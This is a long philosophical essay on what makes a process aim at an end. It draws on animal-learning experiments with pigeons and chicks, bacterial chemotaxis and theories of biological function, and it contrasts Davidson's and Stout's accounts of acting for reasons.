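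Williams and Williams (1969) lit the key and delivered grain as before, but a peck now turned off the light and cancelled the grain. Lesaint, Sigaud and Khamassi (2014), in *Accounting for Negative Automaintenance in Pigeons*, report that most of the birds kept pecking, though less than when pecking was harmless, and lost a significant amount of food. Only one, P19, collected more than 90 per cent of the available grain.

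Whether this dependence works against the birds' end depends on the comparison. The birds peck while the key is lit, when a peck loses them a meal, rather than while it is dark, when a peck would lose them nothing. This is much like Richard's case, because the link between the light and the grain both draws the peck and makes it harmful. But birds whose pecks cancel grain peck less than birds whose pecks don't, and that difference serves their end.

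Schwartz and Williams, in *The Role Of The Response-Reinforcer Contingency In Negative Automaintenance*, made a comparison of the second kind within individual birds. On some trials the key was red and a peck cancelled the grain. On others the key was white and pecking had no effect, and the experimenters delivered grain as often as the bird had earned it on the red trials. The birds were sensitive to the effect of their pecks, but not enough to stop pecking.

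In a further experiment, Williams and Williams lit a second key alongside the first, and pecking this one had no effect on the grain. The birds came to prefer the harmless key. When the experimenters swapped the effects of the two keys without any signal, the birds soon switched keys. The birds seem unable to stop pecking but able to choose where they peck in order to eat. Lesaint and colleagues offer another explanation. Grain reliably followed when a bird went to the harmless key, but followed the other key only when the bird refrained from pecking it. The harmless key could therefore become more attractive through its association with grain, without the bird working out what its pecks would do.

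The pecks may have been of more than one kind. Schwartz and Williams (1972), in *Two Different Kinds Of Key Peck In The Pigeon*, found that differences in reward changed how often pigeons made long pecks but not short ones. They proposed that short pecks come from the bird's normal way of feeding and that food directly increases them, whereas the consequences of pecking control the long ones. If so, there may be no single answer to what the pecking is for, even for one hungry bird at one key.

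### Two kinds of control

Dayan, Niv and colleagues (2006), in *The misbehavior of value and the discipline of the will*, built a model in which Pavlovian and instrumental control compete. Let $p$ be the chance that a trained pigeon holds back from the lit key, $v$ the average amount of food it gets per trial, and $\omega$ the weight of the Pavlovian pull towards the key, between 0 and 1. Once the bird has learned that holding back brings one unit of food and pecking brings none,

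$$p = \sigma\bigl(\mu\,[(1-\omega) - \omega v]\bigr)$$

The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability and maps zero to one half, and $\mu$ sets how sharply the bird favours the stronger tendency. The term $1-\omega$ weights what the bird has learned about its own actions, and $\omega v$ is the pull of the key, which grows with the food the bird expects.

The bird gets food only when it holds back, so $v$ comes to equal $p$ if its behaviour settles down. With $\mu = 5$, the simulated bird nearly always holds back at a Pavlovian weight of 0.2, but does so only about 40 per cent of the time at a weight of 0.8. At a weight of two thirds, it pecks on exactly half the trials, whatever the value of $\mu$. Each meal the bird earns by holding back also makes the key more tempting, which makes it harder to hold back on later trials.

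Dayan and colleagues group Hershberger's chicks with the pigeons. They interpret approaching visible food as an innate, evolved response that overpowers what the chick could otherwise learn to do. In their account, this response is a second process that interferes with the one that learns how to get food. In Hershberger's account, there is a single process that still aims at food, but its feedback is reversed. Chick No. 3 fits both accounts, because it did well by not looking at the cup, which would remove both the reversed feedback and the temptation to approach.

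A later study by Sanabria and colleagues made the pigeon result less secure. Using a slightly different procedure, they found far less persistent pecking, and argued that the remaining pecking was no more than occurs when a light no longer predicts food at all. Lesaint and colleagues suggest that pigeons differ from one another. Their model has two parts, one that attaches value to things like the key and one that works out where actions lead. They gave the first part a weight of 0.9 to imitate most of the 1969 birds, and 0.2 to imitate P19 and the later birds. But the key also stayed lit after a peck in the later study, and Lesaint and colleagues adjusted the weights by hand to match the results, so the model is good evidence only that such differences *could* explain the conflict.

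On any of these accounts, the persistent pigeons still wanted grain, and P19 had evidently found out how to get it. Under the second condition, though, a peck at the lit key was not for the sake of the grain it cancelled, which seems right however hungry the bird was. The verdict on the chicks is less clear, because the same approach got them food in one alley but not in another.

### Bad luck, damage and strange surroundings

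A process can aim at an end and still fail to reach it. The follower at the fork goes the wrong way one time in ten, and one time in a thousand it will do so on three visits in a row. In one of Butterfill's examples, Ashwin buys lilies to cheer up a friend who likes them, but a temporary allergy spoils the present. He was still trying to cheer her up. A few unlucky trials like these can mislead an observer about the sign of $s$, but they don't make $s$ negative, because $s$ measures what tends to happen.

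Damage can make the failure systematic. Hershberger mentions earlier experiments in which researchers altered animals surgically or mechanically so that their corrections took them further and further from their target. The patients with a damaged cerebellum have a similar fault, but the rest of their behavior shows that they are trying to drink. They reach for the glass when thirsty, open their mouths for it, and will presumably accept a straw. The faulty correction is a small part of an activity that otherwise depends on the facts in the right way.

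That answer doesn't work for every kind of damage. A caterpillar might hatch with its nerves crossed and crawl away from every leaf. In another species, caterpillars with exactly the same wiring might crawl away from leaves to find soil in which to pupate. An observer who knew their ancestry could say that the first caterpillar is defective and the second healthy. But if both now work the same way, their histories can't make one aim at leaves and the other at soil. It seems better to say that the first caterpillar has a system whose *function* is to reach leaves, but that its crawling doesn't aim at them.

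Strange surroundings are harder to deal with, because $s$ depends on where one measures it. If $s$ now concerns the direction that would reach the food, rather than the direction in which the food lies, a chick that always walks towards the cup has an $s$ of 1 in ordinary alleys and −1 in looking-glass alleys. The same chick has an overall $s$ of 0.9 if one alley in twenty is a looking-glass alley, and −0.9 if nineteen in twenty are.

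One therefore has to specify which surroundings count. If they are the ones in which the chick's ancestors evolved, then what the chick is aiming at now depends partly on the distant past. Counting whatever surroundings are common today would mean that the chick could lose its aim just because someone built more looking-glass alleys. A more promising approach uses Stout's point that what it is rational to do depends on the information available. On its first trial in the alley, a chick cannot know that the cup will retreat, so its failure is like that of the woman who posts her letter on the night the sorting office burns down, but after ninety trials that information is available to it.

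The condition therefore concerns whether the dependence would keep working against the end once the animal had enough evidence that it did, which makes the condition less like a simple sum over situations. For most of Hershberger's chicks, the dependence kept working against the end for ten days, though he allows that in principle they might have adapted eventually. A chick and a person will need different amounts of evidence, and there may be no exact amount for either.

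### Whether a contrary mover has the opposite end

The contrary mover fails to find food 90 per cent of the time, so one could equally say that it *succeeds* in avoiding food that often. Its $s$ for avoiding food is 0.8, the same as the follower's for finding it. This might seem to imply that every process that systematically defeats one end aims at another.

A process can depend on what would serve an end and still work against that end. A father who lets his young daughter beat him at draughts has to see which moves are good in order to avoid them. This takes the same skill as playing to win, though someone who counted only his wins would think he was very bad at the game. But his play also changes when losing requires something new. If his daughter leaves a piece where he would have to take it and win, he may knock over the board or suggest that she think again.

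Richard's favours, by contrast, reliably fail to win his subordinate's good opinion, but they don't aim at losing it. If forgetting her name were the quickest way to lose her good opinion, he wouldn't forget it for that reason. Similarly, running at the cup kept it out of the chicks' reach, but when it stood still, they didn't look for another way to stay hungry.

The fork has only two paths, so watching the contrary mover there can't settle whether it is avoiding food or merely turning the wrong way. If the experimenter put food on both paths and opened a third with none, an animal that was avoiding food should take the third, while one with a crossed connection between eye and leg might do almost anything. A negative $s$ shows that the dependence doesn't serve the original end, but it takes further evidence to show that it serves the opposite one.

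### Trying to fall asleep

People can also try to do something in a way that prevents it. Suppose a woman has an interview early in the morning and lies in bed trying to fall asleep. She keeps checking whether it is working, and the checking keeps her awake. When she is exhausted, the effort would do no harm, but she falls asleep before she can make it. So she tries hard only on nights when trying hard keeps her awake. Her effort varies with the facts in just the way the second condition excludes, yet she is plainly trying to fall asleep.

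The condition can allow for this if we look at more than the checking. She has also drawn the curtains, put in earplugs and turned the pillow over, each of which makes sleep a little more likely. If a doctor persuaded her that lying there trying to sleep was the problem, she would get up and read something dull. So the dependence that keeps her awake is part of a larger activity that would change once she understood what was wrong. She may find it hard to stop checking, but that doesn't mean she is indifferent to whether stopping would help.

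Someone who knows that an effort is self-defeating is a more difficult case. Butterfill imagines a driver who wants to impress his passenger, Ayesha, and overtakes recklessly even though he knows that bad driving won't impress her. Butterfill insists that the overtaking is purposive. Otherwise, he argues, it wouldn't be irrational, and the driver would be no different from someone so frenzied by the wish to impress her that he overtook on blind impulse, with no purpose. The driver also differs from a man who wrongly believes that Ayesha admires recklessness, since that man is misguided but not irrational.

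Butterfill uses this example against theories like Stout's, on which the reasons that explain an action always favour it. Stout can allow for false beliefs and odd goals, but the driver has neither. One could reply that the driver's real end was to feel daring, which overtaking serves well. This may be true of many such drivers, but insisting on it for all of them just to save the theory would be suspicious.

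The second condition needn't require it if other parts of the manoeuvre depend on the facts in the right way. For example, the driver might wait until Ayesha looks up from her phone, and choose to pass a sports car instead of a tractor. Those choices would make sense as attempts to impress her, even though he knows the attempt as a whole is hopeless. If he would have pulled out even with Ayesha asleep in the back, he is much harder to tell from the frenzied driver.

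## Faculties whose function is to supply useful information

The driver can wait until Ayesha looks up from her phone only because he sees her look up. Under the condition about faculties, aiming requires this kind of reliance. The facts must reach the activity through something whose function is to make useful information available to the rest of the system, rather than by a lucky connection.

### Two prospectors

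Suppose two prospectors are looking for magnetite, a magnetic ore, on a foggy moor. The woman carries a needle that swings towards the ore, and she walks where it points. The man has no instrument, but his boots have magnetised steel toecaps. Real ore would be far too weak to move them, but suppose this ore turns his feet slightly at every step, so that he veers towards it without noticing. Both follow the same path to the same deposit.

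The ore's position helps to produce each of the man's steps as he takes it, and turns him towards what he wants, so he meets the other two conditions. He is also certainly looking for magnetite. But unlike her, he didn't turn left at the boulder in order to reach the ore, but because he happened to be wearing those boots.

The difference would show if they both read on a sign that the nearest deposit was exhausted. The woman would use the same needle to walk past it and look for another, while the man's boots would still turn him towards it. The boots already fail to switch when something else would serve the end, but the condition explains why. The woman sees the needle, so its position can affect anything she decides to do, whereas the ore's pull affects only the man's feet. The condition also excludes more elaborate luck. If the man's clothes happened to contain another lucky device for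 every obstacle on this moor, he would still be coping with them only by luck.

In ordinary life too, two people can do the same thing with the same result, but only one succeeds by accident, because they relied on different things. Butterfill returns to the man who buys lilies to cheer up his friend Sarah. Suppose she doesn't like lilies but enjoys being given flowers. If Ashwin buys her lilies because he thinks she likes them, he cheers her up by accident. If James buys them because she enjoys being given flowers, his success is no accident.

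### Getting information to where it is needed

Information can get into a system without being available where it is needed. Barandiaran and Rama discuss a mistake infants make between about 8 and 12 months. An adult hides a toy at place A while the infant watches, and the infant finds it. After at least three rounds of this, the adult hides the toy at place B, in full view of the infant. A few seconds later, the infant reaches for A. Older infants make the error only after a longer delay, about five seconds at 10 months compared with three at 8 months.

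Infants don't reliably make this error when experimenters study where they look instead of where they reach. They also do better if they are allowed to stand up before searching at B. This suggests that they have often taken in where the toy is, but the information doesn't control their reach. Barandiaran and Rama explain the error as a lack of coordination between well-practised movements and the infant's goal.

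The infant is still trying to get the toy, so the condition can't require a faculty to succeed every time. It requires only that the faculty's *function* be to supply information. The infant's sight is supposed to guide its hand, even though it fails to here. The prospector's boots can't fail in this sense, because guiding him isn't their function.

### How a bacterium finds food

The bacterium *Escherichia coli* is a harder case. It is about two micrometres long and swims by turning several long filaments. When all the filaments turn anticlockwise, they form a bundle and the cell runs fairly straight. When some reverse, the bundle comes apart and the cell tumbles, then sets off in a new, largely random direction. Howard Berg and Douglas Brown tracked single cells in 1972 and found that an average run lasted 0.86 seconds and an average tumble 0.14 seconds. The cell can't steer towards food,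 but it can tumble less often while conditions are improving, so its runs in good directions last longer. Biologists call this *chemotaxis*.

1. Molecules of an attractant, such as the amino acid aspartate, bind to receptors in the cell's membrane. This makes an enzyme attached to the receptors less active.
2. The enzyme normally adds phosphate to a small protein called CheY, which then drifts to the motors and makes them reverse. When the enzyme slows down, the motors reverse less often and the cell keeps running. The response begins about 0.2 seconds after the attractant arrives.
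3. Another enzyme slowly attaches methyl groups to the receptors, which restores the first enzyme's activity even though the attractant is still there. This adaptation takes seconds after a small change in concentration and can take minutes after a large one.
4. Because the methyl groups lag behind, they serve as a record of the recent past. The first enzyme's activity depends both on them and on how much attractant is bound now, so in effect the cell compares the present with a few seconds ago.

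In 1986 Jeffrey Segall, Steven Block and Berg measured this comparison by fixing cells to glass, giving them brief pulses of attractant and other stimuli, and recording which way their motors turned. The cells gave a positive weight to the last second and a negative weight to the three seconds before it. Roughly, if $\bar{c}$ is the average concentration over an interval, a cell tumbles less when

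$$\bar{c}_{\text{0 to 1 s ago}} - \bar{c}_{\text{1 to 4 s ago}} > 0$$

The midpoints of the two intervals are two seconds apart. Berg and Brown's cells swam at about 14 micrometres a second, so a cell running straight would compare places about 28 micrometres apart, or fourteen times its own length. A much longer memory would be of little use, because collisions with water molecules turn a running cell by about 90 degrees in ten seconds.

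Robert Macnab and Daniel Koshland showed in 1972 that bacteria compare concentrations over time rather than between the two ends of their bodies. They suddenly mixed *Salmonella* into a uniform solution with a higher concentration of attractant. The concentration was now the same in every direction, but the cells still stopped tumbling for a while, as they would if they were swimming towards food.

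### Faculty or trigger

Arguably, all this is only a reliable trigger. Julius Adler reported in 1969 that *E. coli* swims towards some chemicals that it can't use as food and ignores others that it can. Its response depends on whether a molecule fits a receptor. The information also has very few uses. When CheY reaches a motor, it works like an instruction to reverse, and the cell can't use the same signal to avoid aspartate when that would be better. In this respect the receptors are more like the man's boots than the woman's needle.

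But the receptors neither move the cell nor digest anything, and it is hard to say what they are for if not sensing. Several kinds of receptor act on the same messenger, so an attractant and a repellent can offset each other. Sensing can also fail while the rest of the system works. Mutants that can't attach the methyl groups run almost without tumbling, though their motors work, and a biologist would naturally say that their sensing is faulty. Adler's useless attractants fit this description too, since a faculty can supply misinformation.

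The case for a faculty seems stronger, as long as "the rest of the system" can consist of just a few motors. Availability comes in degrees. Fulda mentions *Stentor roeseli*, another single-celled organism, which switches between several kinds of avoidance in a non-random order when an irritant persists. Its signals therefore have more uses than those of *E. coli*, though far fewer than a person's sight. The strongest reason to deny that *E. coli* aims at food is its rigidity. The individual cell would keep swimming towards aspartate even if aspartate always led to poison, but this isn't because it lacks a faculty.

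Other bacteria show that the mechanism alone doesn't determine what counts as a faculty. Dretske discussed marine bacteria that contain tiny magnets called magnetosomes. These align the cell with the Earth's magnetic field, which directs it down towards sediment with little oxygen, where it can live. Physically, they work like the prospector's toecaps, and they align even a dead cell. A theory of function has to explain why the magnetosomes nevertheless seem to be *for* directing the bacterium, while the toecaps aren't for directing the man.

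### What makes supplying information a function

In *Function and Teleology*, Garson divides theories of function into two families. *Etiological* theories base an item's function on why the item is there, and *consequentialist* theories base it on what the item contributes to the system it belongs to.

Under the etiological theory Wright proposed in the 1970s, X has the function Z if Z results from X's being there and X is there because it results in Z. Wright later conceded a counterexample, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A man grips a pole, which lets an electric current run through him, and the current prevents him from letting go. He is still holding the pole because holding it lets the current through, but letting the current through isn't the function of his holding it.

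Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander appeal to selection instead. Neander defines an organ's function as what organs of its type did for the organism's ancestors that led natural selection to favour them. If magnetosomes spread because they directed bacteria, then directing bacteria is their function. A damaged eye is still supposed to see, because eyes were selected for sight. Functions can also lapse. Nobody thinks a penguin's flippers are supposed to make it fly, so some philosophers count only recent selection.

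Millikan and Neander disagree about whether supplying information can be a function. Millikan argues that no person's visual system can have the function of maintaining a general correlation between, say, red things and a certain state of people's brains, because it has no control over anyone else's brain. In her view, carrying this kind of information is a side effect, like the thump of a heart. Neander replies that a visual system can have the function of going into a certain state when something red causes it to, which is a function of responding. On this account, a frog's eyes have the function of responding to small, dark, moving things, but not to nutrition, because they can't detect it.

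Neander's view suits the condition about faculties better. Information can be useful without being about what is useful, so a bacterium's receptors only have to respond to aspartate. But Millikan's argument doesn't refute the condition. She emphasises the systems that use a representation, and one could say that sight's function is to produce states that guide those systems successfully.

Robert Cummins's 1975 theory is consequentialist. It defines a part's function as what the part contributes to some capacity of the whole that an investigator wants to explain. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Role Theories of Functional Explanation* gives the example of colour vision. Three kinds of cone cell in the retina respond differently to different wavelengths, cellular connections combine their responses, and the resulting signal goes to the visual cortex. Each part's function is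 its contribution to colour vision, and investigators can analyse the pigments in the cones the same way.

Critics think Cummins's theory assigns functions to too many things. If some dirt gets stuck in a pipe and acts as a valve, it contributes to the pipe's capacity to control the flow. Cummins answers that explaining a whole's capacity by what a part does is interesting only if what the part does is simpler than that capacity and different in kind, and what the dirt does is neither. But the prospector's toecaps pass this test easily, because tugging at a foot is much simpler than finding ore, so they would have a function in his finding it. One could still exclude them by saying that they don't make information available, but then the notion of function would no longer help. Cummins also holds that whether a heart's function is to pump or to make a noise depends on what the investigator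 wants to explain, but what the prospector aims at surely doesn't depend on who is studying him.

Barandiaran and Rama defend an organisational account, on which a part's function is what it does that the other parts rely on to maintain themselves. The liver, lungs and veins can keep going only if the heart pumps blood at a suitable rate, and the heart depends on them in turn. They extend this account to behaviour, where habits support one another much as organs do. Sight presumably has the function of supplying information because so much of what keeps an animal and its habits going depends on it. On this view, an organ's function does not depend on the animal's ancestry or on investigators' interests.

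The account has trouble with the Pacific salmon, which uses its sense of smell to find the stream where it hatched, spawns there and dies. At that stage, smell helps the fish to reproduce but does nothing to maintain the fish. A defender could say that the whole line of salmon maintains itself, but then the function of this fish's nose would depend on more than the fish. The account may also imply that long-blind eyes have no function once their owner's life no longer depends on them, though most people would say that the eyes have a function and are failing to perform it.

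### Animals, artefacts and Swampman

The theories mostly agree about ordinary animals. They disagree more about artefacts, and most about an exact copy of a person that forms by chance.

| Theory | A hawk's eyes | A smoke alarm's sensor | The copy's eyes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected effects (Millikan, Neander) | Have a function because of what eyes did for the hawk's ancestors | Has one through its makers' purposes or a history of copying alarms that worked | Have none at first |
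| Causal role (Cummins) | Have a function in any capacity they help to explain | Has one on the same basis | Have the same functions as the original's |
| Organisational (Barandiaran and Rama) | Have a function while the hawk's maintenance depends on them | Has one only through the people who rely on it | Have a function from the start |

Garson notes that a broken camera malfunctions because it can't do what its manufacturer made it to do. This account makes the functions of artefacts easy to understand, but it relies on somebody's purposes to explain them. Fulda likewise regards the goals of thermostats and guided missiles as derivative, since their designers set them. A flat battery in a smoke alarm endangers the family rather than the alarm.

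The chance copy comes from Davidson, who in 1987 imagined lightning destroying his body as he stood in a swamp and, by coincidence, turning a dead tree into his exact physical replica. The replica, *Swampman*, walks home, greets Davidson's friends and seems to write philosophy. Davidson argued that it would have no thoughts, because it lacks the right history.

Suppose Swampman sees a bus about to leave and starts to run. He swerves round a pram and waves at the driver, exactly as Davidson would have done. On the selected-effects theory, his eyes have no function, because they have no history of selection. If the condition about faculties uses this theory, Swampman isn't running in order to catch the bus.

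That is very hard to believe. A defender can reply that the theory concerns the real nature of functions, and that everyday judgements about bizarre cases are no better a guide to that than to the chemistry of water. Some philosophers also allow learning to create functions, so Swampman's eyes might acquire one after he has used them successfully for a while. But then he would at some point start aiming at buses without any change in how his running worked. The two caterpillars with identical wiring raised the same difficulty, and it seems better to say that things that now work in the same way aim at the same thing. Koons reaches a similar view by removing the historical element from Taylor and Wright's definition, so that a system's teleology depends on its present internal organisation and on general facts about causes and chances.

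It is fair to credit Swampman and not the prospector, even though both depend on an enormous coincidence, because Swampman needs luck only to come into existence. After that, his eyes give him information about buses, prams and anything else in front of him, and he can use it for whatever he wants to do. The prospector needs luck at every step, because the connection between the ore and his feet is itself a coincidence.

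### Whether "useful" assumes the end

Information is always useful *for* something. If it has to be useful for the end in question, one must know what a process aims at before one can check whether the process meets the condition. In *Grounds for Cognition* (1994), Radu Bogdan deliberately explains cognition by goal-directedness, rather than the reverse. On his account, organisms need guidance to their goals because they are goal-directed, and this guidance explains cognition, so cognition can't help explain having goals.

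However, "useful" in this condition need not mean useful for that particular end. A hunger striker looks for a tray of food to push it away. On both the selected-effects and the organisational accounts, his eyes have their function largely because they help creatures stay alive, but he is using them to refuse food. We can therefore establish that he has a faculty for supplying information before we know why he is looking at the tray.

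The term "information" could also make the condition circular. Garson points out that most analyses of biological information already rely on the idea of function, so they can't help to define function. Dretske's notion of *indication* avoids this. A ringing doorbell indicates that somebody is at the door if, in that neighbourhood, it rings only when somebody is. In his example, people start making doorbells out of nuts, squirrels start ringing them, and the ringing no longer indicates a visitor. This account needs only facts about which things occur together. Dretske requires a perfect connection, but a looser statistical one would be enough for the condition.

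If survival is itself an end of the organism, the account explains other ends by taking this one for granted. The selected-effects theory avoids this problem because it requires only that ancestors with better eyes left more offspring, whether or not anything aimed at this. The organisational account is more vulnerable, since Barandiaran and Rama call self-maintenance the system's main goal. Its best defence is to drop that description when explaining functions. One can say, without mentioning goals, that the heart keeps the liver going and the liver helps to keep the heart going. A candle flame also keeps itself going, by melting the wax that feeds it, but it is not a counterexample, because it has no faculty that supplies information and so fails the condition.

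### Whether history returns

The proximate condition excluded causes that only helped to build a system. But if a faculty's function depends on natural selection, the condition about faculties seems to let those causes back in.

Whether an organ counts as an eye could depend on its history, even though light and nerve signals explain what the animal is doing now. Similarly, a genuine banknote may differ from a perfect forgery only in who printed it, but a ticket machine accepts either because of the paper and ink. A condition on what counts as an eye therefore doesn't contradict a condition on what explains the animal's current behavior.

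But on this reply, whether Swampman is trying to catch a bus can still depend on his history. The reply is also hard to reconcile with the idea that a process aims at an end because of how it works, since two processes that work the same way could then differ in whether they aim at an end because their histories differ. A notion of function based on present organisation seems to suit this condition better. Biologists can keep the historical notion for saying what a diseased kidney is supposed to do.

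The usual complaint about present-based theories, that they can't explain malfunction, matters less here. An eye that has stopped working altogether supplies no information to any activity, so it can't help that activity meet the condition. Only partial or occasional failures matter, like the infant's. In the infant's case, the rest of the child still relies on sight, which is enough for sight to have its function on the organisational account.

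### Plants and growth without a separate faculty

Plants have no eyes or brains, but a seedling bends towards the light, which looks like directed growth. If the condition requires a separate sense organ, it may exclude too much.

Phototropism, the bending of plants towards light, relies on a separate faculty for detecting the light. In 1880 Charles Darwin and his son Francis described experiments on grass seedlings, which bend mainly below the tip. The seedlings failed to bend when the Darwins covered only the tips with small opaque caps, but still bent when they covered the lower part instead. The tip detects the light and sends a signal downwards, which later botanists identified as the hormone auxin. More auxin reaches the shaded side, where the cells grow longer and so bend the shoot. Similarly, in roots, cells in the cap at the tip detect gravity and cells further back do the bending.

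Sensing and growing may be harder to separate in other cases. When wind bends a young tree, its trunk grows thicker, and some of the cells that register the strain may be the same ones that divide. The best reply is that a faculty needn't be a separate organ. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Cummins's method as first dividing a capacity into simpler capacities and then finding the structures responsible for each. One structure can have two capacities. The condition requires that something in the tree registers the strain and that the tree's growth depends on its doing so, even if both happen in a single cell.

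Fulda also counts development, DNA repair and protein folding as goal-directed. Much of development and DNA repair probably meets the condition, since cells respond to chemical signals from one another and special proteins detect damaged DNA. Protein folding does not meet it, because a chain of amino acids settles into a low-energy shape, much as a ball settles at the bottom of a bowl, and nothing in the chain has to register which shape the cell needs. Fulda would presumably take this exclusion as evidence against the condition.

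The hardest case would be a plant that sent out roots at random and kept only those that reached water, because the others dried up. Its roots would end up where the water was, though nothing in the plant had registered the water's location. Real roots do respond to moisture, but the condition implies that this imaginary plant's growth doesn't aim at water. That may seem harsh, but a grass fire spreads in a similar way without aiming at dry grass. It sends sparks in every direction and keeps burning only where they land on something dry.

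## Whether facts or the agent's beliefs explain the activity

People sometimes act on false information from faculties such as memory. Suppose a man wants a banana and walks to the kitchen because he remembers seeing one there. His daughter ate that banana an hour ago, and the only one left in the house is in his coat pocket. He is plainly going to the kitchen in order to get a banana, even though going there won't get him one.

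Suppose a man walks to the kitchen to get a banana, unaware that the banana is in his pocket. This is a problem for any account on which a process aims at an end by responding to facts about what would serve that end. Such an account would have to explain his walk by the fact that going to the kitchen is the way to get a banana, but that isn't a fact. He need only reach into his pocket, but this fact has no effect on him. Denying that he is aiming at a banana would imply that nobody can ever look for anything in the wrong place.

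### Davidson's answer

According to Davidson, the most direct explanation of such a walk is always the agent's attitudes and beliefs, rather than facts about bananas. In a passage that Stout quotes, Davidson says that someone who acts for a reason has a favourable attitude towards actions of a certain kind and believes that their action is of that kind. He calls this pair the *primary reason* for the action, and holds that it also causes the action. The man wants to get a banana and believes that going to the kitchen is a way to get one. This explains the walk equally well whether or not there is a banana in the kitchen.

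Facts still matter on this view, but only indirectly. In Stout's example, Boris returns a jacket because he can't afford it. His finances explain why he believes he can't afford it, and that belief explains why he returns it. If he had believed this only because he misread his bank statement, he would still have returned the jacket.

Stout rejects this view, but he sets out the argument for it:

1. When someone acts on a false belief, the belief explains the action and no external fact does.
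2. The same explanation works just as well when the belief is true.
3. So the most basic explanation is the same in both cases.
4. So external facts are no part of the most basic explanation, even when the belief is true.

Stout accepts the first two steps but denies that the third follows. The inference needs the further assumption that if we can completely explain an action without mentioning a fact, then that fact is not essential to any basic explanation of the action. Stout compares this to treating explanations as Russian dolls, with the beliefs inside the facts. He thinks explanations by fact and by belief are of different types, so neither has to contain the other.

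A man who wants a banana and believes there are some in the kitchen will walk there even if someone has moved them without his knowledge. If someone changes his belief and leaves the bananas alone, he goes somewhere else. This is good evidence that his belief is the more immediate cause, but it covers only the next few seconds. Once he sees the empty fruit bowl, he will try the cupboard, and eventually he may go out for one. Where he ends up after ten minutes therefore depends a good deal on where the bananas are. Davidson can explain this by a series of new beliefs, but the explanation then has to mention the facts at each step.

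Stout also argues that a person's existing beliefs and intentions don't fully explain even a simple act. To turn on a light, a person has to find out whether their finger is in the right place, and nobody has a settled belief about that while still crossing the room to the switch.

One could instead defend the third step by appealing to what the agent is aware of. Acting on a true belief may feel exactly like acting on a false one, so it may seem that the agent can't be directly aware of the fact itself. Stout replies with the example of Sarah, who has an exact double. He may be unable to tell at a glance which of them he is looking at, but if it is Sarah, he sees Sarah. He could also tell them apart, for instance by following her home, even if he doesn't do so.

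### Difficulties for the belief-desire account

Reasons for an action should count in its favour, and Stout (2004), in *Internalising Practical Reasons*, argues that the agent's beliefs and desires usually don't. A football referee should blow the final whistle after 90 minutes of play, not counting time lost to injuries. A referee who blows it after 85 minutes, thinking that 90 have passed, has made a mistake. But if the rule were to blow the whistle when the referee *believes* that 90 minutes have passed, the same referee would have followed it.

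In some exceptional cases, the agent's reason is the belief itself. The philosopher Jonathan Dancy describes someone who believes a cliff is crumbling and stays off it because that belief would make him nervous enough to fall. His belief would be just as good a reason if the cliff were solid. Dancy regards the case as unusual.

A defender of Davidson can accept all this by separating what justifies an action from what causes it. Michael Smith holds that truths justify actions and psychological states cause them. Stout objects that this splits an action into two stages, in which a person first reasons from the facts to a belief or intention, which then moves the body without any further reasoning. The objection is fair against a theory on which a finished plan sets off a fixed movement, but it is weaker if the man keeps revising his beliefs as he walks, because then he is still reasoning when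 he opens the cupboard.

A more serious difficulty concerns what beliefs and desires are. Someone who believes that it is raining may take an umbrella or go into the garden to shower in the rain, depending on what they want. A single piece of behaviour therefore fits many different pairs of belief and desire. Functionalist philosophers define such states by their role in producing behaviour. Stout asks us to replace the words "belief" and "desire" with "A-state" and "B-state", and to assign pairs of these states to a person so that they fit whatever the person does. Learning that someone has a certain A-state and B-state wouldn't make their behaviour seem sensible. It seems sensible when we use the words "belief" and "desire" because we already understand them in some other way.

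Davidson's view of belief also makes it hard to explain what animals do. He argued that an interpreter can't credit someone with believing that a squirrel, rather than just some furry animal, ran up a tree unless that person is disposed to describe it as a squirrel. He concluded that only creatures with language have beliefs. Butterfill points out that if Davidson also thought that all purposive action is intentional, he would have to say that only language users act purposively, so a dog barking up the tree would have no purpose. Stout thinks that behaviour can often show what someone believes without words. If some furry animals are edible and others aren't, we can tell which sort a hungry person takes this one to be by whether they try to catch it.

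### Stout's answer

Stout begins with facts and explains belief afterwards. Bernard Williams argued that this can't work. There could be a reason for a man called Owen to join the army even while Owen has no inclination to join, so the reason alone can't explain his joining. Something else has to connect him to the reason, and that seems to be belief. Stout replies that the same fact can move Owen on one occasion and not on another. When it does move him, we can say that he believes it, but the belief isn't another of his reasons. This reply would explain nothing if the two occasions differed only in whether the fact moved him. Stout therefore needs to say what belief is without assuming that we already know.

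Stout uses the *version of practical rationality* from his definition of intentional action, which can contain fixed goals and false assumptions. One version has the goal of eating a banana and the assumption that there is a banana in the kitchen. It recommends going to the kitchen, provided that there is no better way to get one. This recommendation follows from applying the version to the man's surroundings, not from a built-in goal of going to the kitchen. If the hall door were locked, the same version would recommend going round through the garden. The man therefore still responds to facts about doors, floors and furniture, and is wrong only about the banana.

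On this view, a belief is a feature of how someone's activity works, and the person doesn't use the fact of having it as a premise. The referee takes for granted that 90 minutes have passed when he applies the ordinary rule, without reasoning from "I believe that 90 minutes have passed".

The 1991 thesis defines belief more exactly. Someone believes that *p* if, in situations where they do no further perceiving or reasoning about whether *p*, they do what would be rational if *p* were true. This distinguishes a belief that someone isn't using from one that they could easily acquire. Stout believes that grass is green even while thinking about something else, because he could act on it without checking. He doesn't yet believe that there is a dandelion in the middle of his lawn, because he would first have to look out of the window.

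The definition also lets Stout separate beliefs from goals. He first identifies the goal from situations in which the truth is so obvious that anyone at all rational would act on it. If the man reliably takes bananas that are right in front of him, even when there are apples too, his goal is to get a banana. Where the man goes when he can't see any bananas then shows where he believes they are.

But what is obvious to one person may not be obvious to another, so this procedure seems to need facts about the man's mind from the start. Stout can answer that perceiving is part of the mechanism by which the man pursues his goals. That avoids mentioning beliefs, but we then have to work out together what he is after and what he can perceive. This is similar to the interdependence that Stout criticises in other theories.

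False assumptions can also make the account too broad. The swelling shed door does what would keep thieves out if they came only on damp nights. Stout can exclude the door because a version of practical rationality must also be sensitive to how things are. If someone props the door open with a chair, the door has no other way to stop the thieves, whereas the man can find another way to the kitchen.

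Hershberger's chicks are harder to classify. They ran at the food cup, which would have been sensible if approaching it had brought it closer. Stout treats a false belief as something that has gone wrong in a process that normally gets such facts right. So unless the chicks had such a process, it is misleading to say that they were after food and had a false belief about the alley. It is doubtful that they had one, because most of them kept running at the cup after ten days of evidence that this didn't bring it closer.

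### Ashwin's lilies

Butterfill thinks philosophers like Davidson and Stout may be describing different things. He calls the two sides the *Mentalist* and the *Teleologist*, and compares them using the example of Ashwin, who buys lilies to cheer Sarah up. Suppose Sarah likes lilies and also enjoys being given flowers of any sort. Either fact would justify buying her lilies, but Ashwin's reason might be only one of them. The two sides disagree about what makes that fact his reason.

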